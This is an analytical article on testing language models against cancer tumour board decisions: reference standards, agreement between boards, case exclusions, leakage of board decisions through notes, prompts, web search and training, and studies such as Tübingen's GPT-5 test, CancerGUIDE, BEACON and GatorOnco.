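Capobianco and colleagues do not discuss HealthBench and did not design their test to explain its scores. The contrast has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be right.

HealthBench assesses qualities such as accuracy, communication, awareness of context, completeness and knowing when to send someone to a doctor, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The Tübingen test scored only the treatment category, so a model that had become much better at explaining a biopsy report, or at asking which test results were missing, would not have scored higher. The prompt also limited the model to a two-sentence recommendation, which left little room for questions or concerns.

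The limit on length matters for another reason. HealthBench scores can depend on how long the answers are, and *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) corrects for this with a formula that OpenAI introduced for HealthBench Professional:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

For HealthBench Hard, the report sets c at 0.0000784 on a scale where full marks are 1, so an answer of 4,000 characters loses 15.7 percentage points. The adjustment moved two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 38.3% to 32.0% and from 38.6% to 41.2% respectively. Some of GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o might also come from longer answers, and a two-sentence limit would remove that part. Length is unlikely to explain all of it, because under this formula a 46-point increase would require almost 5,900 extra characters per answer.

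The nine treatment categories may also be too coarse to show an improvement. GPT-4o-mini, a much smaller model, came within six cases of the other two. This suggests a model can often find the right category without much expertise, perhaps because a description of widespread cancer already points to systemic therapy. A better model might choose a more suitable drug or order the treatments better, but the Tübingen scoring would not measure either improvement.

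Studies with more detailed scales show how much the choice of scale affects measured agreement. In *Assessing the accuracy of the GPT-4 model in multidisciplinary tumor board decision*, three raters compared GPT-4's recommendations with board decisions for 610 patients. The average score was 3.59 out of 4, about 90% of the maximum, but only 67.5% of the recommendations matched the board's decision completely. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence as a Decision-Support Tool in Urological Tumor Boards*, GPT-4o agreed with the board in 56.1% of cases. Its raters used a four-level scale and marked an answer down if it left out a relevant option, whereas the Tübingen clinicians accepted any single match. These studies covered different patients and cancers, so the scale alone cannot explain the gap between 56% and 85%. Even so, stricter scoring would probably have left GPT-5 more room to improve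 on GPT-4o.

With only 100 patients, the test could also easily have missed a real improvement of several percentage points. But the small sample cannot fully explain the result, because if GPT-5 had improved as much at choosing treatment categories as it did on HealthBench, some sign of it should have appeared even in 100 cases.

The most troubling explanation is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 towards the benchmark, and there is some indirect evidence for this. In the same interview for The Cognitive Revolution, Singhal said OpenAI's closest medical advisers translate the views of hundreds of physicians into "evals and model training data". He described a cohort of about 260 physicians and said his team had built HealthBench with the same group. GPT-5 could therefore have learned the conventions of the benchmark's criteria without training on any of its conversations. But Singhal was describing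 the company's general practice, and did not say that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on HealthBench or used its rubrics as a reward.

The Tübingen result does little to strengthen this suspicion. A model trained towards HealthBench might well show no gain in treatment categories, but so might one that had become better at talking to patients and no better at choosing between surgery and chemotherapy. The tests measure different things and the treatment categories are coarse, which would be enough to produce the contrast without any training towards the benchmark.

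Two further tests could separate these explanations. The Tübingen team could regrade the existing two-sentence answers by drug and order of treatment, as far as their length allows. If GPT-5 then scored higher than GPT-4o, the nine categories had been too coarse to show an improvement. The team could also add several hundred cases and grade them under the old categories. If GPT-5 scored higher only in this second test, the original sample had been too small.

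The useful check for benchmark training is a blind comparison of full-length answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 by physicians who work outside OpenAI and do not use its rubrics. OpenAI has since run a comparison with some of these features. It asked physicians to answer health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians rated their answers alongside those from several models. Across 3,500 reviewed answers, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model from May 2026, above both the physicians and the older models. These ratings are better evidence than a rubric score from a language model, but OpenAI organised the comparison, and the panel did not assess treatment plans against a tumour board's decisions.

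### What the authors conclude

Capobianco and colleagues found no sign that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at choosing a treatment category in gastrointestinal cancer. OpenAI had offered no evidence on that question in its launch announcement. They write in the abstract that identical concordance contradicts OpenAI's claims of superiority, which is more than their evidence supports. A non-significant difference does not show that two models are equally good, and OpenAI's claim to have built its best model for health questions covers far more than treatment categories. Later in the paper, they write more cautiously that the claims "may be overstated, at least in the oncology domain we tested".

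The researchers also write that 85% concordance means "roughly 1 in 6 recommendations could be incorrect", but 15 in 100 is 1 in 6.7, closer to 1 in 7. More seriously, they treat the rate of disagreement with the board as a possible error rate. They did not ask independent experts to judge the 15 disagreements, so nobody knows how many of GPT-5's recommendations in those cases were wrong, acceptable alternatives or better than the board's.

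In another study, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT-4o) in Supporting Tumor Board Decisions*, GPT-4o's plans for 102 patients agreed poorly with those of the hospital's tumour board. Two raters preferred the board's plans overall. One scored the board's plan higher in 36 cases and the other in 34. But they scored the model's plan at least as high in the remaining 66 and 68 cases, so many of the disagreements were evidently not mistakes by the model.

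The true error rate in Tübingen could also be higher than 15%, because an answer in the right category can still name the wrong drug, and the board may have been wrong in a case where the model agreed with it.

The age of the cases may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. The board made its decisions in 2022 and 2023, and the models answered in August 2025. If a guideline changed in between, a model with older knowledge would be more likely to match the board than one that followed the new guideline, which could hide a real improvement in the newer model. The paper does not describe the individual disagreements, so readers cannot check whether newer guidelines explain any of GPT-5's six colorectal mismatches.

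The authors warn about several other dangers that they did not test. They argue that models sound confident even when they are wrong, but they did not measure how confident GPT-5's answers sounded or whether anyone would have acted on them. The clinical case narratives also differ from what a patient might upload, such as a single pathology report with a worried question. Patients who use ChatGPT may not get the version of GPT-5 that the researchers tested, because the website sends each question to either the fast version or the reasoning one.

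Their privacy argument does not depend on how often GPT-5 agreed with the board. The patient at the launch event had uploaded her pathology report, and the authors object that OpenAI did not discuss what happens to such documents. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not protect reports that patients upload to commercial chatbots outside its scope.

Capobianco and colleagues call for independent tests of health claims on standardised, publicly available datasets. Their own 100 cases are not public because the records are sensitive, so other researchers have to request access. This makes the result harder to check, but a public dataset would carry the same contamination risk as HealthBench.

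## Choosing the board and the cases

The Tübingen researchers compared GPT-5 with decisions that their own hospital's board had already recorded. Anyone planning another test could instead convene a panel of specialists, score the answers against published guidelines, or follow patients to see how they fare. A high score means something different under each of these reference standards. The score also depends on which patients the researchers leave out. In an example below, the same model scores 82% with one set of exclusions and 90% with another.

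### Four reference standards

| Reference standard | What it measures | Main cost | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded board decisions | Agreement with what one hospital's specialists recommended | Extracting and anonymising records | Local habits and unrecorded facts count against the model |
| A panel convened for the study | Agreement with specialists who saw the same documents | Specialists' time | No patient's treatment depends on the answer |
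| Published guidelines | Whether the guideline allows the recommendation | Building a scoring key and keeping it current | Sensible exceptions count as errors |
| Patient outcomes | Whether patients live longer or better | Years of follow-up, usually in a randomised trial | Without randomisation, differences between patients look like effects of treatment |

Using recorded decisions requires little new work from specialists because they have already made them. Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025), in *CancerGUIDE*, warn against a related shortcut, taking the treatment a patient received as the correct answer. That treatment also reflects the patient's preferences, the supply of drugs, the hospital's protocols and the physician's experience. Part of this objection also applies to board recommendations, because a board may take into account that the hospital cannot obtain a drug that month,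 while a model given only the case notes lacks that information.

CancerGUIDE gives an idea of what a convened panel costs. The researchers hired 12 board-certified oncologists and one doctor in specialist training to read the notes of 121 patients with non-small-cell lung cancer and trace each patient's path through the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) guideline to a treatment. A case took 46.5 minutes on average at $500 an hour, or about $390. At that rate, the 121 cases would take 94 hours and cost $47,000. The paper reports a total of more than 130 hours, which would cost at least $65,000. Second readings of 11 cases account for about nine of the extra hours.

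That money paid for one doctor to read each case, and one doctor is a poor substitute for a board. In *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons' Initial Recommendations*, a tumour board replaced the surgeon's plan entirely for 54 of 216 patients and added to it for another 83. Having five specialists spend 46.5 minutes each on a case would cost about $1,900, or $190,000 for a 100-patient test.

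CancerGUIDE assigned 11 cases to two doctors each. With the guideline open, the doctors still chose the same treatment in only seven. Two of the four disagreements concerned whether the patient's earlier care had followed the guideline, one came from an assumption about the patient's history, and one came from a staging error. Even the best models, o3 and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, matched the doctors' treatment in only 36% of cases. The task was hard because the notes averaged almost 55,000 characters and the answers included 48 different final treatments.

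### Agreement as a substitute for expert labels

To avoid paying for labels, Unell and colleagues tried using a model's agreement with itself. They ran each model ten times on every patient's notes. When the runs almost always ended in the same treatment, that treatment became the label. Otherwise, the case counted as an error. The resulting scores ranked eight model versions in nearly the same order as scores based on doctors' labels did (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). The two sets of scores differed by about 8 percentage points.

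Agreement between different models worked less well for this purpose. When the researchers used any path that two or more models agreed on as the label, the errors grew and the ranking did not improve. Agreement was more useful for judging single answers. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, a classifier that used how often a model repeated its answer and whether other models gave the same one picked the correct answer about 80% of the time.

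An 8-point error is larger than the gap between the best and seventh-best of the eight model versions, which was under 7 points. With labels based on self-agreement, a model can also score well by repeating the same mistake. DeepSeek-R1's consistency in choosing a treatment was almost unrelated to whether the treatment was right (a correlation of 0.13). A developer can use such labels to find weak answers before paying for experts, but they are not a sound basis for an outside test, because the model's own answers would determine what counts as correct.

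### Guidelines and outcomes

A guideline has the advantage over a board of giving everyone the same answer, but boards often have good reasons to depart from it. *Evidence-based cancer care* compared German guidelines with an Austrian board's recommendations for 579 patients with breast or colorectal cancer. The board followed the guidelines completely for 78.2% of patients and made major departures for 60 (10.4%). Patient preferences explained 24 of these departures, and other illnesses explained nine. *Guideline adherence of tumor board recommendations in lung cancer* reports that a Munich board followed the guidelines in 75.5% of its recommendations and went beyond them in another 15.6%.

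A model that recommended the guideline treatment for every Austrian patient would have disagreed with the board in about a fifth of cases, but scored 100% on a test marked against the guideline. Neither score would show whether the model could recognise a patient who needs an exception. Guidelines can also conflict, as the Manchester and European ones do for the woman with rectal cancer.

Outcomes matter most to patients but are the hardest standard to use, because nobody can see how a patient would have done on a different treatment. Rieke, de Bortoli and colleagues (2022), in *Feasibility and outcome of reproducible clinical interpretation of high-dimensional molecular data*, followed patients whose cases had been considered independently by molecular tumour boards in Berlin and Heidelberg. Those who received a treatment both boards had recommended lived significantly longer than the others.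 But the boards agreed most often when a treatment had clinical evidence behind it, so these patients may have lived longer because their cancers were more treatable. The survival analysis included only 34 people.

A randomised trial would solve this problem but would be expensive. Suppose that, among patients for whom the board's and the model's recommendations differ, five-year survival would be 60% under the board's recommendations and 65% under the model's. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 1,470 such patients in each group. If the recommendations match for 85% of patients, the researchers would have to screen almost 20,000 to enrol enough.

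For a first test of a new model, recorded decisions are the practical choice, provided the researchers also find out how much another board's decisions would have differed.

### How often two boards agree

In *The sarcoma ring trial*, Roohani, Handtke and colleagues (2025) sent five cases of soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, to 21 specialist boards in Germany and Austria. Every board received the same scans and pathology results and was told that each patient was fit and wanted maximum treatment. In the median case, only 33.3% of the boards chose the most common recommendation. For a tumour behind the knee, the 21 boards proposed 18 different plans.

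Some of these differences are small. The researchers had counted chemotherapy before surgery and chemotherapy after it as different plans. They had also separated plans with and without regional hyperthermia, which heats the tumour to help other treatments work. When they merged these plans, median agreement rose to 47.6%.

A model test usually compares the model with a single board, so the more relevant figure is how often two boards agree with each other. It follows from the published counts. If nᵢ boards choose option i, then

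chance that two of the 21 boards agree = sum of nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) ÷ (21 × 20)

For one abdominal tumour, 11 boards recommended surgery alone, nine recommended surgery with radiotherapy and one wanted another biopsy. Two boards picked at random would agree 43% of the time. The average across all five cases, using the merged categories, is 31%.

Although the boards reached different decisions, they rated the consensus among their own members at 9.5 out of 10. A unanimous meeting is therefore weak evidence that another hospital would have reached the same decision. Roohani and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to a lack of trials comparing the treatments, and partly to routines each centre has developed over time.

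Agreement was higher in lung cancer. In Hoeijmakers, Heineman and colleagues' *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations* (2020), 11 Dutch boards reviewed the same 10 patients and agreed on treatment 57.3% of the time (kappa 0.43, which corrects for chance), even with treatments grouped into only four broad categories. The researchers deliberately chose difficult patients, so the figure probably understates agreement on an ordinary weekly list. Much of the disagreement began with staging, where agreement was only 63.5% although every board had the same images.

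A Danish study used a broader range of cases. Four university hospitals considered 60 fictitious lung cancer patients and disagreed about the stage or the aim of treatment in 16 (27%). Gouliaev, Szejniuk and colleagues (2025) report this result in *Discrepancies in regional lung cancer multidisciplinary team decisions can be reduced*. For their own study, they brought together 52 specialists, in five regional groups, to reconsider 15 of the hardest cases. One radiologist and one nuclear medicine specialist presented the scans to everyone. The groups agreed on the stage in 10 cases, up from three, but recommended the same treatment in only five.

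Agreement can also look high when one answer is very common. In a British study by Tirotta and colleagues, *Assessment of inter centre agreement*, 12 boards assessed 21 patients with sarcomas at the back of the abdomen. The boards agreed 85.4% of the time on whether a surgeon could remove the tumour, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.37, where 1 is perfect. Roohani and colleagues report that in 11 of the 21 cases, some boards planned surgery to cure the patient while others recommended only palliative treatment.

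These results come from different cancers and different definitions of agreement, so no single rate applies to a new test. Evaluators need to measure agreement between boards themselves, by asking a second board to judge at least a sample of the test cases. Without this, they cannot know how high a model's concordance could reasonably go.

### Agreement between molecular tumour boards

The Berlin and Heidelberg boards each received the same genetic data on 40 patients with advanced cancers and no standard treatment left. A typical patient had about 300 molecular changes. Rieke and colleagues found that the boards' lists of treatment options overlapped by 66% on average, using this measure:

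overlap = options on both lists ÷ number of options on the shorter list

This rule is generous because it counts the overlap as 100% when one board lists a single drug and the other lists the same drug and two more. The boards agreed less when the evidence came only from laboratory studies. They recommended 25 different drug combinations between them but had only one in common.

Rieke and colleagues cite agreement rates of 40% and 86% from two earlier studies. The study with the higher rate covered melanoma and lung cancer, where the meaning of many mutations is well established, and its patients averaged 2.6 changes each. Agreement between molecular boards therefore depends heavily on which patients they see. The Berlin and Heidelberg decisions date from 2016 to 2018, and the databases these boards rely on have improved since then.

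### Recommendations that hospitals do not carry out

Hospitals carry out most board recommendations. Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026) report rates of 64% to 96% from the literature they reviewed in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*.

The lowest rate in that range matches the one in *Guideline adherence and implementation of tumor board therapy recommendations*, a study of gastrointestinal cancer. The hospital fully carried out 469 recommendations (64%) and departed from 151 (21%), and the researchers could not trace the other 112. Excluding the untraced cases would raise the rate to 76%. Patients received surgery as recommended in 86% of cases but chemotherapy in only 54%, often because the plan changed during treatment. Other illnesses and the patient's wishes were the most common reasons for a departure.

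The largest of these studies, *Cross-sectional increase of adherence to multidisciplinary tumor board decisions*, checked 3,815 cases from three boards in Bonn. Doctors carried out 80.1% of the recommendations and departed from 8.3%. Of the departures, 36.5% were due to the patient's wishes, 26% to the patient's death, and 24.1% to a doctor's decision based on other illnesses or side effects.

The rates for molecular boards are harder to compare because many patients are very ill and some recommended drugs are difficult to obtain. In the Berlin and Heidelberg study, 22 of 40 patients (55%) started at least one recommended treatment. *Assessing the Impact of Comprehensive Genomic Profiling on Therapeutic Selection* followed 48 patients whom molecular boards in Portugal had discussed. Doctors offered targeted treatment to 13 of them, but two of those 13 died before receiving it.

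Evaluators should therefore compare the model's answer with the board's recommendation and record the treatment given separately. If the model recommends surgery and the patient later refuses it, the recommendation was not necessarily a mistake. But if a plan fails because of heart disease already mentioned in the notes, both the board and the model could have predicted the problem. Evaluators who record why each patient's treatment departed from the board's recommendation can flag these predictable failures before they see the model's answers.

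### Selecting the cases

The simplest fair way to choose cases is to take every one that a board discussed in a given period. Jo and colleagues did this at Bundang, where they screened 113 consecutive cases and kept 107. Their sample reflects the board's workload but includes few rare cancers. Only three of the 107 patients had cancer of the ampulla of Vater, where the bile duct enters the bowel.

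Stratified sampling, with a fixed number of cases per tumour group as in Tübingen, gives more information on the rarer groups but a less representative average. Suppose that colorectal cancer made up 40% of the Tübingen board's cases and each of the other four groups 15%. Weighting GPT-5's results by these shares would lower its concordance from 85% to 81%. Researchers who stratify can report both the weighted and unweighted figures.

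Exclusions have a larger effect. Here are two invented models tested on 100 patients, 20 of whom have atypical cases.

| | Typical cases (80) | Atypical cases (20) | All cases (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A matches the board | 72 (90%) | 10 (50%) | 82 (82%) |
| Model B matches the board | 70 (87.5%) | 14 (70%) | 84 (84%) |

If the researchers drop the atypical cases, model A's concordance rises from 82% to 90% even though its answers have not changed. Model A also moves ahead of model B, which does better on the atypical cases.

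Exclusions can remove a large share of a board's cases. In *Validation and implementation of a mobile app decision support system*, researchers in Cologne compared an app (not a language model) with a board's decisions on prostate cancer. They began with 2,412 cases and analysed 1,873. They reasonably removed 140 discussions that were not about treatment, but they also removed 264 cases in which the board was waiting for information, 85 patients with more than one active cancer, and 50 whom the board had recommended for clinical trials. The right answer in the 264 waiting cases was to hold off, so a tool that always names a treatment would have failed all of them.

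Leaving out trial patients, as the Tübingen team also did, matters more in some cancers than in others. *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations in Patients with Multiple Myeloma* covers 290 cases of a blood cancer, and the board recommended a trial in 104 of them, so leaving these out would discard more than a third of the cases. Hospitals carried out only about a third of the trial recommendations. A model cannot identify which trials are open unless its input includes that information, which is a reason to score these patients separately.

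Limiting the Bundang test to new diagnoses and clear decisions would probably have made every model look better. All four models disagreed with the board in 17 of the 107 cases, though this never happened among the 31 patients whose tumours surgeons could not remove. The odds of it were about five times as high for patients whose cancer had returned or who were already in treatment. They were about ten times as high when the board's members had agreed only weakly, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 69. The best protection against inflated scores is to write down the exclusion rules before running the models, and to publish the results for excluded patients alongside the main ones.

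### What the board knew and the model did not

A missing fact can cause a disagreement that has nothing to do with judgement. At the Danish meeting, the groups could not agree on whether to aim for a cure in three cases because the case descriptions left out the patient's performance status.

Tests of language models often leave out patient details such as performance status and other illnesses. Jo and colleagues list age, scan reports, biopsy results and blood tests among the inputs for Bundang, but not performance status or other illnesses. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* describes a test in Augsburg that used 20 molecular cases. The researchers left out age and other illnesses because they reasoned that treatment depended mainly on the tumour's biology and earlier therapies. This is easier to defend for a molecular board than for an ordinary one, because a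 molecular board leaves the final decision to the treating physician.

Written summaries can also make the task too easy. The Dutch boards had to work out the stage from images and often disagreed about it. A model that receives a radiologist's written conclusion can skip that step. The notes may even reveal the board's decision, which would make the test less independent.

To limit these problems, evaluators can use the documents that doctors prepared before the meeting, as Jo and colleagues did. They can also ask an attendee to record any decisive fact that came up only in discussion, then run the model with and without those facts. For older cases, evaluators can recover such facts only if the minutes are unusually detailed.

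The date of the cases also matters. The Augsburg team chose cases from June to August 2021 because ChatGPT's training data ended that September. This reduced the risk that the data would include treatments the board could not have considered. With newer models, the same precaution requires recent cases.

### BEACON

A Paris study called BEACON deals with several of these problems by using invented patients. The first available version of its registry entry (NCT07739121), from August 2026, is titled *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*. The sponsor, the city's public hospital group Assistance Publique - Hôpitaux de Paris, updated the entry on 7 October 2026. The updated entry lists the study as still recruiting, with a completion date of 31 March 2027, and contains no results.

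The 100 planned enrolments are synthetic cases, 20 each for breast, lung, urological, digestive and gynaecological cancers. Two boards and six language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, will judge each case independently. There are eight boards in all, so some must cover more than one cancer site. A website will reveal each case only when the board presents it, so members cannot read ahead. Each model will answer every case five times in separate sessions, without web access.

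BEACON divides every recommendation into five parts: the aim of treatment, surgery, radiotherapy, drug treatment and further tests. For each part, two recommendations score 2 if they select the same options, 1 if they share at least one option and 0 if they share none. The researchers score each model against each board, and the two boards against each other. If the two boards averaged 1.5 with each other and a model averaged 1.5 with them, the model would differ from a board no more than another board does. Where the boards disagree, the researchers label that part of the case "equipoise", the medical term for real uncertainty about which option is better. Independent experts then review the disagreements without knowing which answers came from a model. A separate measure counts recommendations that could cause serious harm.

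The August version also included a guideline matrix, a table that classifies each option as recommended, acceptable or unsupported under European and US guidelines. The researchers planned to finalise it before collecting any data and apply it equally to boards and models. It would have helped where both boards shared a habit that the evidence does not support. The October version does not mention the matrix and replaces the original main measure, a weighted kappa, with the average score described above. These changes are harmless if they were made before anyone had compared the answers, so readers of the eventual results should check the dates.

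The design has other limits. All five participating hospitals are in or near Paris, and their boards may share habits that boards elsewhere lack. The August entry also excludes ambiguous cases and questions that current guidelines cannot resolve. These exclusions are likely to raise concordance, as in the example with models A and B, and probably also agreement between the boards.

Synthetic cases give every board and model the same information, and the researchers can publish them without exposing a patient's records. But each BEACON case is a complete form with the cancer's stage, biomarkers, performance status and other illnesses filled in, so it doesn't test whether a model can find a crucial fact in a long record or detect conflicting reports and missing tests. There is also no real patient who might refuse the treatment or whose outcome could be checked later.

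CancerGUIDE provides some evidence on how much this matters. Unell and colleagues used a language model to write synthetic patient notes in two ways, then compared the resulting scores with those based on real notes and doctors' labels. Both sets of synthetic notes ranked the models in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.90, but the scores were off by about 11 percentage points with one method and 43 with the other. BEACON's cases may be much better, and its comparison between boards does not depend on real records. Even so, its results will be more reliable for identifying which model agrees most with the boards than for estimating how often that model would agree with them on real patients.

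## Keeping the test independent of the model

Even with a well-chosen board, the test gives a misleading result if the board's decisions have already reached the model. They can leak through the case notes, the training data, the prompt, a web search, or people who worked on both the model and the test. If a developer trains a model on one hospital's decisions and then tests it at the same hospital, part of the score reflects local habits.

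### The breast cancer test of GPT-5.5

Dindelegan, Poupel and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management*, compared GPT-5.5's answers with the care that 86 patients received at a breast surgery centre in Cluj-Napoca, Romania. They wrote a short anonymous description of each patient and left out everything doctors learned after the operation. They fixed the prompt after pilot runs, started a new conversation for each patient and asked no follow-up questions. All runs took place on 10 and 11 July 2026, at medium reasoning effort and with web search on.

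The model made eight decisions per patient and matched the reference in 625 of 688 (90.8%).

| Decision | Matches out of 86 | Source of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tumour or the whole breast | 75 (87.2%) | Operation performed |
| Use an oncoplastic technique (reshaping the breast) | 71 (82.6%) | Operation performed |
| Type of armpit surgery | 80 (93.0%) | Operation performed |
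| Breast reconstruction | 69 (80.2%) | Operation performed |
| Chemotherapy before surgery | 72 (83.7%) | Whether the patient had received it |
| Hormone therapy | 86 (100%) | Guidelines, confirmed by a surgeon |
| Radiotherapy | 86 (100%) | Guidelines, confirmed by a surgeon |
| Targeted therapy or immunotherapy | 86 (100%) | Guidelines, confirmed by a surgeon |

The three perfect scores all come from decisions whose reference answers the researchers took from international guidelines. The prompt told GPT-5.5 to follow such guidelines, and the model could look them up online. These scores show that GPT-5.5 and the researchers applied the guidelines the same way, which is useful but is not agreement with an independent board. Without these three decisions, the model matched the reference in 367 of 430 cases, or 85.3%.

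### Case notes that contain the plan

Each patient's description listed any treatment she had received before surgery. The researchers then asked GPT-5.5 whether it would have proposed chemotherapy before surgery, and counted its answer as correct if it matched what had happened. The description therefore already contained the correct answer. GPT-5.5 gave a different answer in 14 cases, so it did not always copy, but nobody can tell how many of the 72 matches depended on the hint.

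Dindelegan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They included the earlier treatment because a surgeon needs to know about it when planning the operation. They could have asked about chemotherapy in one conversation, using the notes from the time of diagnosis, and about surgery in another, using the later notes.

Deleting the board's conclusion from the notes is often not enough to hide the decision. If the notes on the woman with rectal cancer mention an appointment to plan her radiotherapy, they reveal the decision even without the final paragraph. Li and colleagues used a stricter rule for their recorded meetings. For each statement in the case summary, slide captions and questions, a language model checked whether the board could have known it when making the decision. The rule kept earlier treatments and their results, but removed the findings of an operation that the board was about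 to approve and any remark that a drug under discussion had since been started.

The model could only delete text from the summaries and captions, because in a first attempt it had tended to rewrite whole sections. A second check found mostly inconsistencies, such as a fact the model had removed from one question but left in a related one. Language models made all these judgements. With only 100 cases, evaluators can also ask a clinician who does not know the board's decisions to read the edited notes and mark any phrase that reveals one.

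### Published cases, prompts and web searches

Hospital records are unlikely to be in a model's training data unless someone has published them, but Li and colleagues' cases come from YouTube, where any developer could have collected the transcripts. The usual precaution is to use only cases that the board discussed after the model's training data ends. Evaluators need that date for the exact version they test, since a developer may add newer data in an update.

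Prompts can leak information in a less obvious way. Suppose evaluators try ten prompts on the same 100 cases and report the best result. If every prompt would match the board 85% of the time in the long run, chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100) = 3.6 percentage points

The best of ten results will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too high, which raises 85% to about 90.5%. This increase of about 5.5 points is an upper estimate, like the 0.8 points for the best of 20 model versions on HealthBench, but it is far larger because a tumour-board test has so few cases.

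In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a review of 59 studies of computer support for tumour boards, Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) report that several teams had to refine their prompts repeatedly to get recommendations in line with guidelines. This does no harm if the teams refine the prompt on separate pilot cases and stop changing it before the test begins. Dindelegan and colleagues left their pilot sessions out of the analysis, but they do not specify in their methods section whether the 86 patients included any from the pilot.

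Web search creates two further problems. If a case is public, the model may find it and the board's answer. Even if the case is private, as in Cluj, the model can find guidelines published after the board met. Some of the Cluj patients had surgery in early 2025, more than a year before the model searched. Dindelegan and colleagues kept search on because doctors would use the model that way, but they warn that the same prompt might produce different answers later as websites change.

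Evaluators who want this realism can save every search query and every page the model opened, then repeat the test with search off. If the score drops sharply, the saved pages will help explain why. Evaluators can also give the model a fixed copy of the guidelines in force when the board met. BEACON avoids the problem by giving its models no web access.

### Evaluators who helped build the system

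People who helped build a system may favour it when they choose cases or grade answers, even without meaning to. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) evaluated an IBM Watson Health product at a hospital in Bangkok and lists employees of that company among its authors. Their affiliations are disclosed, so readers can take them into account when judging the results.

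A statement of financial interests does not reveal every connection. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) declare no competing interests in *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*. Their model, GatorOnco, comes from the University of Florida, and five of the university's oncologists rated its treatment plans. According to the initials in the author contributions, two of the five had also helped annotate the patient cases. The raters did not know which plans came from the model, but those two might have recognised plans they had worked on. A report can resolve such doubts by stating who built the model, selected the cases and graded the answers. A stronger precaution is to have outsiders grade the answers.

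### Training a model on the board's decisions

When a tumour board's decisions or comments help shape the model, they become a training signal. This is a sensible way to build a tool for a hospital, but it changes what a test there can show.

*Expert-Guided Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support in Precision Oncology* (Lammert, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) describes MEREDITH, which uses Google's Gemini Pro to suggest treatments based on a tumour's genetic changes. The first version searched only the medical literature. A molecular tumour board at a German cancer centre commented on its suggestions for 10 fictional patients, and the researchers added trial databases, drug approvals, guidelines and studies of how particular tumours respond to drugs. The same board supplied the reference recommendations for these cases.

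The improved version of MEREDITH agreed with the board's recommendations 94.7% of the time. Similarity in meaning between the two sets of suggestions, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.71 to 0.76. Lammert and colleagues therefore brought the system closer to this board on these cases. The result is weak evidence about new patients or other boards, because the board's feedback and the test used the same 10 cases. MEREDITH also listed a median of four options per case, compared with the board's two, and a longer list has more chances to include the board's choice.

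GatorOnco's developers separated their training and test patients. They further trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 282 billion tokens of text, more than half of it from the university's medical records. The university's oncologists then annotated 395 patients with colorectal cancer, using notes from each patient's first visit to an oncologist. The developers used 276 of these patients for training, 40 for validation and 79 for the final test. They also kept all 395 patients' notes out of the 282 billion tokens, which removed the most obvious route for contamination.

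In the reinforcement learning step, the model earned this reward:

reward = G × (1 + 0.5 × drug overlap)

G is 1 if the model picks the same type of treatment as the oncologists' annotation and 0 if it does not. The overlap is twice the number of drugs on both lists, divided by the combined length of the lists. For example, if the annotation names FOLFOX (folinic acid, fluorouracil and oxaliplatin) and the model proposes CAPOX (capecitabine and oxaliplatin), the lists share one drug and have five entries in total. The overlap is therefore 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, and the reward is 1.2. The reward is 1.5 for an exact match and 0 if the model proposes surgery instead of chemotherapy. Because the reward measures agreement with the university's own oncologists, CAPOX gets a lower reward than FOLFOX here even if another hospital would consider it just as good.

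On the 79 test patients, GatorOnco named exactly the same set of suitable treatment types as the oncologists in 73 cases (92.4%). Three general or medical models without this training did so in 55 to 68 cases. In the blind ratings, the model's plans scored 4.09 out of 5 for correctness and the oncologists' plans 4.11, and both scored 4.22 for safety. These are good results for a small model, and they support the claim that GatorOnco can handle new patients at the University of Florida. They don't show whether it would work elsewhere, because the annotators, raters and patients all came from the same health system. The developers split the patients at random within groups of similar age, sex, tumour site and stage. This keeps training patients out of the test set, but both sets still reflect local habits.

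Lyu and colleagues plan to publish the 79 test cases, so others will be able to check the result, but later models may then train on them.

*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (2026) describes HemaGuide, a system for blood cancers that can draw on a memory of more than 2,000 tumour-board cases without any training. On 45 difficult cases, it matched board decisions more often than the underlying models did alone. If the memory and the test cases come from the same board, HemaGuide can look up how that board treated similar patients.

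### Training on many boards

Li and colleagues' recordings come from 219 meetings, so a model trained on them is less likely to learn the habits of a single hospital. When they divided the cases into training and test sets, they kept all the cases from each recording in the same set, but a hospital that posts its meetings regularly could still appear in both.

They describe their small model's rise from 1.58 to 1.86 as an improvement of about 18%, but it is a gain of only 0.28 points on the 1-to-5 scale. Some of that gain came from formatting, because the untrained model failed to produce a readable conclusion in 22 of the 184 test cases, and each of these automatically scored 1.

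| | Average score | Unreadable answers | Average without unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.58 | 22 | 1.66 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.67 | 3 | 1.68 |
| After reinforcement learning | 1.86 | 4 | 1.88 |

The last column, derived from the published figures, shows that fine-tuning barely changed the score of the readable answers. Fine-tuning had a larger effect on another rubric, which grades four kinds of decision separately, raising the average from 1.78 to 2.11. However, unreadable answers lowered the untrained model's score on that rubric too.

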